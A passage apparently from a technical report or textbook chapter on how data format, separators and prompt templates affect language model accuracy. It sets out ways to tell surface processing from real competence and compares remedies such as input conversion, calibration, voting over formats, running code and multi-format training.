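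Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without using the word "knowledge", as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it cheated, but when it fails they assume that the capacity is missing. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the capacity under test. They describe three, and format could involve any of them:

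- The task may include an extra demand, such as counting commas to find the salary column.
- The model may have too little computation available before it has to answer. Qwen3-32B's much smaller loss with TOON when it could reason first fits this.
- Another process in the model may interfere, for example a habit of copying the template of the solved examples.

A dispute about letter puzzles closely resembles the disputes about tables. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did much worse when critics scrambled the order of the alphabet. The critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the list, so this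 may hardly affect them.

Whether an extra demand counts as auxiliary depends on what the test is for. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Counting commas is independent of knowing what "best paid" means. But if the test is of whether a model can read CSV files, counting commas is part of the capacity, and a model that miscounts lacks some of it. Two people can therefore agree on every result of a format test and still disagree about the model's competence because they have different capacities in mind.

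### When an appeal to hidden competence is testable

The worry is that this argument can excuse any failure. A defender can always say that the model has the ability but some obstacle interfered, and then nothing would count as evidence that a model can't do something.

Firestone's examples suggest avoiding this by identifying a possible obstacle to performance and testing again without it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists guessed that poor control of their hands was the obstacle, so they designed a test that didn't involve hands. They found that babies stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, which suggests that they do know something about gravity. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because of the shape of their throats, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs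 and short phrases but never the grammar, so the shape of the throat alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

The method has also confirmed a failure in machines. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one was inside the other, but stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers other explanations, but the networks chose between the same two answers as people did, and the images were clear enough, so a real difference in ability remains the best explanation.

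For a format test, an appeal to hidden competence should meet four conditions:

1. It names the obstacle before the new test, for example "the model loses count of the columns".
2. It predicts where failures will occur. If the obstacle is counting, they should be rare in a three-column table.
3. Someone removes the obstacle without giving away the answer, such as by numbering the fields in every row, and accuracy recovers.
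4. The same help does little for a system that really does lack the ability.

Spiess and colleagues happened to run a test of this type. When a program crashed on its input, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time. The prompt told the model to give an output and didn't mention errors. After the researchers added an instruction about errors and one solved example, the model named the right error 81% of the time. The example didn't reveal which error each program would raise, so most of the ability must have been there already. The researchers also checked for a side effect with a prompt that asked the model to track types as well, and it predicted errors that didn't happen in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

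Another approach is to measure the ability in a second way. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing grammar and word prediction in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. One asked the model a question, such as which word is most likely to come next. The other read the model's probabilities directly, for example those of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The direct readings generally gave equal or better results, and Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to the question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. With an open model, a tester could compare the probabilities of "Legal" and "Sales" after the CSV and JSON versions of the staff list. But these probabilities aren't a clear measure of competence, since format had enormous effects on them too in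 the FormatSpread tests.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Some of the disagreement comes from treating understanding as one thing that a system either has or lacks. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) call this the *singleton fallacy*. A person might be able to use the word "door" correctly in sentences, point to a door, or realise that someone who approaches with a heavy box and shouts "door!" wants help. These are different kinds of understanding, and people have each of them to different degrees.

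A model might explain perfectly what a salary is and find Ben's salary in the staff list in any notation, but still fail to join two tables. The failed join would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand what salaries are.

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude that "Neither stochastic parrot nor full understander fits the current evidence." (A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.) In one of their examples, GPT-4 deciphered 51% of messages in a simple code when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A pure pattern-matcher would struggle to decipher new messages at all, and a reader with a firm grasp of the code wouldn't depend so heavily on how likely the solution was. Newer reasoning models do much better,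 though the effect hasn't disappeared.

Saying that a model understands "to some extent" can be a way to avoid the question, since it is compatible with nearly any result. The claim becomes useful when it specifies a task and a range of formats. For example, a tester can check the claim that a model finds the highest value in tables of up to 50 rows in CSV, Markdown and JSON, but not in tables with rows and columns swapped.

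### What each kind of change shows

How much a changed answer tells us depends on how likely it would be under each explanation:

```
strength of evidence = P(change | surface processing) / P(change | deep processing)
```

Suppose a model that matches surface patterns would change 30% of its answers after a switch from commas to bars, and a model that recovers the content would change 2%. The ratio is 15, so a changed answer is strong evidence of surface processing. Now suppose the new schema needs a query with two extra joins. The pattern-matcher might change 50% of its answers, but the other model might change 40%, because the query is hard. The ratio is 1.25, which is almost no evidence. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of them for a real model.)

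| Change | Added work | What a loss suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another separator or an extra space | Almost none | Surface processing, if the input is short |
| New numbers for the nodes of a graph | Almost none | Use of the old numbering as a cue |
| Rows in another order | Little, unless the question is about order | Use of position, if accuracy depends on the answer's row |
| CSV in place of JSON | More counting, less text | Surface processing or miscounting |
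| Table turned on its side | Much more counting | Mostly difficulty in finding cells |
| Facts split among more tables | A harder query | Very little about understanding |

The best evidence of surface processing comes from format changes that add no work to the task and remove a known cue, as when Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes of their graphs.

Newer models have produced less of this strong evidence for the simple argument than older ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy hardly varied between table notations, and GPT-4.1's average spread was small when only the prompt template changed. Their larger failures tend to involve changes such as new schemas, where extra work or missing information is a good alternative explanation. However, few of these tests cover the strongest models of December 2026.

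Even a clear effect of separators may not fully support step 5. If a model gets 90% of four-option questions right with commas and 87% with bars, the separator has some influence on its answers, which is a kind of surface processing. But random guessing would get only 25% right, so something in the input other than the separator must be guiding most of the answers. It could be the content, or a cue that both formats share.

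### Stable answers from a shortcut

A model can look as if it understands when it relies on a cue that all the formats share. For example, a program that always returns the department of the second person in the staff list will answer "Legal" whether the list is in CSV, Markdown, JSON or HTML. Its spread is 0 and its answer never flips, because Ben stays second in the list when the notation changes.

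A model that has memorised its answers can also be consistent across formats without understanding the questions. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a giant table of stored sums wouldn't be competent at addition, since it couldn't answer a sum that wasn't in the table. Such a system could still recognise "7 + 5" in a dozen notations.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their predictions became far less accurate when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The models had learned what taxis usually do, which is enough for ordinary routes, but not a coherent map.

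So a tester should also change the content and check that the answer changes when it should. If Ben and Chi swap salaries, the right answer becomes "Sales", although the list looks almost the same. Spiess and colleagues did something similar by keeping each function and changing its input. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 80%. Gemini predicted every output correctly for 97% of the functions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. This is much better evidence that Gemini follows the code than a stable score on the original questions would be.

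### What to conclude from a result

This procedure assumes that the versions are equivalent, the scoring is fair and the differences between versions are larger than those between repeated runs. The conclusions apply only to the model, settings and kind of question tested.

1. If the spread is small and few answers flip, conclude that these formats make little difference here. To support a claim about understanding, shuffle the rows and then change some of the facts. If the model keeps up with both, it is probably answering from the content. If it fails after the shuffle, it was probably using position.

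2. If the spread is small but many answers flip, look at how often the model gets the flipped questions right over repeated runs in a single format. If it is right about half the time, it was unsure anyway, and the format only tipped the balance. If it is nearly always right in CSV and nearly always wrong in JSON, with other questions going the opposite way, the format is deciding those answers. Look for something that the questions in each group have in common.

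3. If the loss grows with the size of the input, check the smallest tables. A model that does equally well in both formats on five rows and falls behind on 500 can evidently read both, and it probably loses count or loses track of distant cells. That is a limit on performance if the question is whether it understands the table, and a limit on competence if the question is whether it can handle long files. If the gap is already large at five rows, length isn't the main cause.

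4. If the loss remains unexplained, have the model rewrite the input in the better format before it sees the question, and compare the copy with the original. As a control, have it copy the input unchanged, which gives it similar extra computation.
   - If the rewritten copy is correct and the answers recover, while plain copying doesn't help, the model was able to extract the content from the bad format. It just didn't do so reliably while answering.
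   - If plain copying helps as much, the model needed more computation, and the new format may be irrelevant.
   - If the copy has errors, the model has trouble reading the format.
   - If the copy is correct and the answers are still wrong, look for the fault in a later step, such as comparing the salaries.

5. Conclude that the model relies on surface patterns if a change that adds almost no work causes a large loss on short inputs, and the loss follows a cue that the tester can name. Removing the cue should lower accuracy, and putting a misleading one in its place should produce the particular wrong answers that the cue predicts.

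## Making a model depend less on format

People who use a model can often reduce its format sensitivity without knowing whether it comes from surface processing. The easiest remedies change the input, others change how the system gets its answer, and the hardest retrain the model. A remedy may help the model recover content from an awkward format, or it may only avoid that format or add it to those the model already handles. The difference matters when the input is in a format nobody planned for.

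### Converting the input

The simplest remedy is to have a program convert every input to a format that did well in tests. For uploaded files, this reduced disagreement far more than voting over repeated runs did. Conversion costs almost nothing per question, but it doesn't make the model better at reading other formats, so any file that bypasses the converter still causes the same errors.

### The character between solved examples

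Few-shot prompts need something to separate one solved example from the next. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests 30 separators, each a punctuation mark, symbol or line break, while keeping the examples the same. It uses three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a line break as the separator and 33.7% with an ampersand. Gemma-2-9B ranged from 30.8% with a question mark to 60.2% with an exclamation mark, and GPT-4o from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an @ sign. The spreads on ARC-Challenge were much smaller, between 1.8 and 10.5 points. A single character can account for most of a spread. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with a question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other 29 separators.

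The scoring method may explain part of the effect. The researchers ranked answers by log-likelihood for the open models, the method that exaggerated prompt sensitivity in the tests by Hua and colleagues. For GPT-4o, they extracted the answer letter from the reply after the standard extraction rule failed.

Su and colleagues also write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU scores don't support this for the three smaller models when all three get the same separator. Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the separators, Gemma with five and Llama-3.1-8B with none.

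To find out why the separator matters, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then used feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, to compare the importance of the correct key with that of the other keys. The correct key's relative importance was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. They describe this as steering the model's attention, but it may only reflect the difference in accuracy, because a model that answers correctly more often will naturally depend more on the correct key.

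The remedy they recommend is a line at the start of the prompt that names the separator: "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by X". Average accuracy over the 30 separators rose in all nine comparisons. (The paper's summary table has the MMLU labels and two of the gains mixed up. The figures here follow its detailed results.)

| Benchmark and model | Average, not named | Average, named | Spread, not named | Spread, named |
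| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 49.2% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
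| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 51.5% | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7% | 70.2% | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The spread fell in only five of the nine comparisons, so naming the separator makes the model more accurate but not reliably less sensitive. On ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, the new line also included a notice that solved questions would follow, which may have helped by itself. Still, naming the separator probably helps the model recover the content, because the model needs that information to find where each example ends.

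Su and colleagues also recommend line breaks and exclamation marks as separators. The open models did well with both, but GPT-4o scored 67.1% with line breaks and 61.0% with exclamation marks, below its average of 69.3%.

### Showing the model a different schema

For a database, developers can change the schema the model receives and leave the stored data alone. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* tests three such changes:

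- A view is a stored query that acts like a table. A view that joins `posts` and `pay` would give the model back the original staff list.
- Partitioning shows the model only groups of tables that past queries used together.
- Renaming replaces obscure names. In one database, a column called `label` records whether a molecule causes cancer, and the new name is `carcinogenic_flag`.

The researchers merged 11 databases into one with 75 tables. They used half of 1,534 questions as the record of past queries and tested on the other half.

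| Model | Original | Views | Partitions | New names | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.8% | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.1% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.9% |

With all three changes, Gemini correctly answered 74 questions it had previously missed, but missed 42 it had previously answered correctly. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the net gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the new errors occurred because a partition left out a necessary table or the system chose the wrong view. On a database of card games, accuracy fell by 5.4 points. Joining every table into one huge view wouldn't solve the problem, because joins can drop rows. In the paper's example, unnecessary joins reduced a count from 498 to 377.

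The paper also attributes some errors to misleading new names, but its two examples look more like faults in the benchmark. The first question is about the branch with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. The model sorted branches by a column called `crime_count_95`, while the benchmark's reference query counts accounts dated 1995. The second question is about a customer's nationality, but the reference query returns a column called `Segment`.

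The prompts left out the column descriptions that come with these databases, so the new names partly supply missing information. The views join tables so that the model doesn't have to. Neither change makes the model better at using the original schema.

### Calibration

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several methods for making models less sensitive to format. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, and measured the spread in results across ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

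Their best result without training came from batch calibration, which assumes that a format pushes the model towards certain answers whatever the question. It estimates the push from a batch of questions and subtracts it:

```
score(y, x) = log P(y | x) − average over the batch of log P(y | xᵢ)
```

Suppose the average log-probability in a batch is −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no". For one question the values are −0.6 and −0.9, so the model would normally answer "yes". Subtracting the averages gives calibrated scores of −0.2 for "yes" and +0.3 for "no". The answer becomes "no" because "yes" was less likely than usual for this question and "no" was more likely.

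Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. It needs no training and almost no extra computation, but it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Calibration also fails when one answer really is more common than the others. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", the batch average reflects both that and the model's bias, and calibration subtracts both. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one class account for 90% of each task. Among five methods, calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the ordinary prompt at 2.7. So calibration corrects a bias in the answers without improving how the model reads the input, and it works only when the tester knows roughly how common each answer should be.

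Seleznyov and colleagues also advise ranking the answer options by probability instead of having the model write an answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with ranking and 16 with written answers. But Hua and colleagues found ranking far less stable than written answers for a Gemma-2 model of the same size. The most likely reason for the difference is that Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match exactly, while Hua and colleagues used a judge, so whether the advice holds probably depends on how written answers are scored.

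### Averaging and voting over formats

A system can also ask the same question in several formats and combine the answers. Averaging the probabilities significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight small models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could distort the average. Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces randomly chosen tokens in the input and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot. It ranked last of the five methods on both balanced and unbalanced tasks.

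A majority vote across formats is less vulnerable to one bad format, and it works without access to probabilities. On ten tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, and barely changed accuracy. Some spread remains because the result still depends on which formats are included.

A majority vote across formats reinforces the answer the model usually gives. If the model has a 70% chance of being right in each of five formats, and its errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 40% and all the wrong answers are the same, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Using five formats also takes five times as many calls as using one. Voting combines the answers without improving how the model handles any one format.

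### Reasoning first, or handing the work to code

Reasoning before answering barely reduced the loss from word-level changes in *Brittlebench*, and *CodeGraph* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for graphs. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo six tasks, each with the graph described in six ways, and tested three methods: answering directly, reasoning in words first, and writing a Python program that an interpreter ran. Every prompt included one solved example. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst description, in percentage points.

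| Task | Gap, direct | Gap, reasoning | Gap, code | Average accuracy, direct | Average accuracy, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an edge between two nodes? | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Count a node's neighbours | 43.4 | 50.6 | 3.2 | 44.6% | 97.9% |
| Count the nodes | 28.6 | 37.4 | 3.2 | 85.6% | 98.7% |
| Count the edges | 33.6 | 30.0 | 21.8 | 28.3% | 92.7% |
| List a node's neighbours | 36.0 | 37.2 | 3.8 | 36.5% | 97.5% |
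| Is there a cycle? | 7.4 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 86.9% | 92.1% |

Reasoning in words widened the gap on four of the six tasks, while code clearly helped much more. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current reasoning models, so its result with reasoning in words is weak evidence about them.

A model that writes code doesn't have to count or do arithmetic itself, but it still has to copy the graph from the prompt into Python lists. It hardly had to design a program, since the solved example already contained a function for the task. Accuracy in counting edges was still only 77.0% with the encoding that lists each node's neighbours, compared with 98.8% for a plain list of edges. This gap probably comes from the copying. The first encoding mentions every edge twice, once for each end, so if the model copies everything, its code will count each edge twice.

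A program can find the highest salary in a table of 5,000 rows without missing any, but the model has to specify which column contains salaries. For this reason, GPT-3.5's Python programs usually failed on tables whose rows and columns had been swapped. It's safer for the program to open the original file than for the model to copy the data. It's also safer to print the column names and a few rows before calculating anything.

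### Training on several formats

Simple forms of training on varied formats have had little success in making models less sensitive to format. Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with random separators in place of the usual line break in its chat template. Its MMLU scores then had a spread of 2.2 points across 30 separators, compared with 1.1 points after the same training with the usual line break. The standard training had therefore left little sensitivity to remove. They suspect that another reason random separators didn't help was that the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

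Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in varied formats using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary prompts, but the spread in accuracy across formats narrowed significantly for only one of eight models and widened for another. The accuracy gain held for new combinations of familiar separators and labels. But when the training data came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompts, so the gain came mostly from practice on the tasks.

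Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, changed the type of question instead. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. This changes the requested answer as well as the input, and some versions are harder than others. A model solved a version if it got at least two of the three wordings right. These are the results for GLM4-9B:

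| Training | Solved in at least one version | Solved in all four | Second figure as share of first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| All questions in four versions | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| Random 30% in four versions | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Most inconsistent 30% in four versions | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Multiple choice only, as much data as the 30% mixes | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

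The last row is a good control because it shows that extra practice on multiple choice doesn't carry over to the other versions. Rewriting 30% of the questions gave most of the gain. But guessing can inflate the first column, since a model that guessed on the true/false version would get half of the questions right. In about 8% of ratings, human checkers judged that a rewrite hadn't preserved the answer, so some of the inconsistency comes from the rewrites.

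Model size mattered more than the training. Without this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four versions, compared with 19.6% for the 9B model after the full training.

All four types of question were in the training data, so these results don't show what happens with an unfamiliar format. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems, which gave it new questions in familiar formats. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 54.3% to 55.2% on multiple choice, from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions and from 62.1% to 62.3% on true/false.

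### The held-out format test

To find out whether training taught a model to recover content, testers can train it on some formats and test it on others that it didn't practise. If it learned to recover content, the gain should carry over. If it only learned more surface forms, the gain should stay with the formats it practised. For tables, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

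| Training | CSV, Markdown, JSON | Unseen formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSV only, same amount of data | 66% | 64% |
| All three, and the model learns to recover content | 75% | 73% |
| All three, and the model learns only those forms | 75% | 65% |

The CSV-only model shows how much of the improvement comes from practice with tables in general. The test questions and tables must also be new. HTML and LaTeX appear in most models' training data, so at least one unseen format should be a newly invented notation, with a short explanation of its syntax in every prompt. A new combination of familiar separators is a weaker test.

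Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, came closest to this, using prompt templates instead of table notations. Their training method needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers each question in every training format.
2. If more than half of the formats give the same answer, that answer becomes the training label. If not, the method skips the question.
3. Training makes the label more likely in every format, and pulls the probabilities in uncertain or dissenting formats towards those in the confident ones.

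The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, using five or ten formats, and tested it on five others. Accuracy and agreement across the unseen formats generally rose with the number of training formats, though results on one dataset got slightly worse at ten. They improved again with all 15 formats, but those include the five test formats. This is evidence that the gain extends to formats the model hasn't practised, at least for familiar tasks. The model's activations for different versions of the same question also became more alike, while those for questions with different answers stayed distinct.

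The method can also make a model more consistently wrong, because the majority answer is sometimes wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement between formats rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but the F1 score, already very low, fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, used a harder test, with new tasks as well as new templates. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Training on several templates usually helped, especially when each batch of training examples used only one template. For Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the score with the worst template, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.21 to 0.36. But for every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of the models' performance.

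Two more elaborate methods did no better overall. One penalised the model for giving different probabilities in different templates, which worked on familiar tasks but mostly not on new ones. The other trained the model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Its representations separated equivalent prompts from different ones very well when the correct answer was attached, but hardly at all at the end of the prompt, before any answer. The model has to recover the content at that point, so Sadrieh and Štefánik reasonably conclude that the training didn't generalise.

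### Choosing a format and rechecking it

For most users, converting the input and running calculations in code will be better value than training. The choice of format depends on the model, so it needs a test that is easy to repeat:

1. Collect about 600 real questions with known answers, and set half aside.
2. Write the data for the first half in two or three plausible formats, with everything else in the prompt the same. Name any unusual separator.
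3. Run each format at least twice. Choose the most accurate, or the shortest if the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs.
4. Confirm the choice on the other half. Save the exact prompts, the answers, the model's version and the date.
5. When the model, the prompt or the service changes, rerun the saved questions in the chosen format and the runner-up. Compare them question by question. If 15 of 300 answers are right only in the runner-up and five only in the chosen format, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is enough to justify a larger test.
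6. If important questions still flip, move the calculations into code first, then try a vote over three or five formats. Consider training only if the same task will recur many times, and keep at least one format out of the training data for testing.
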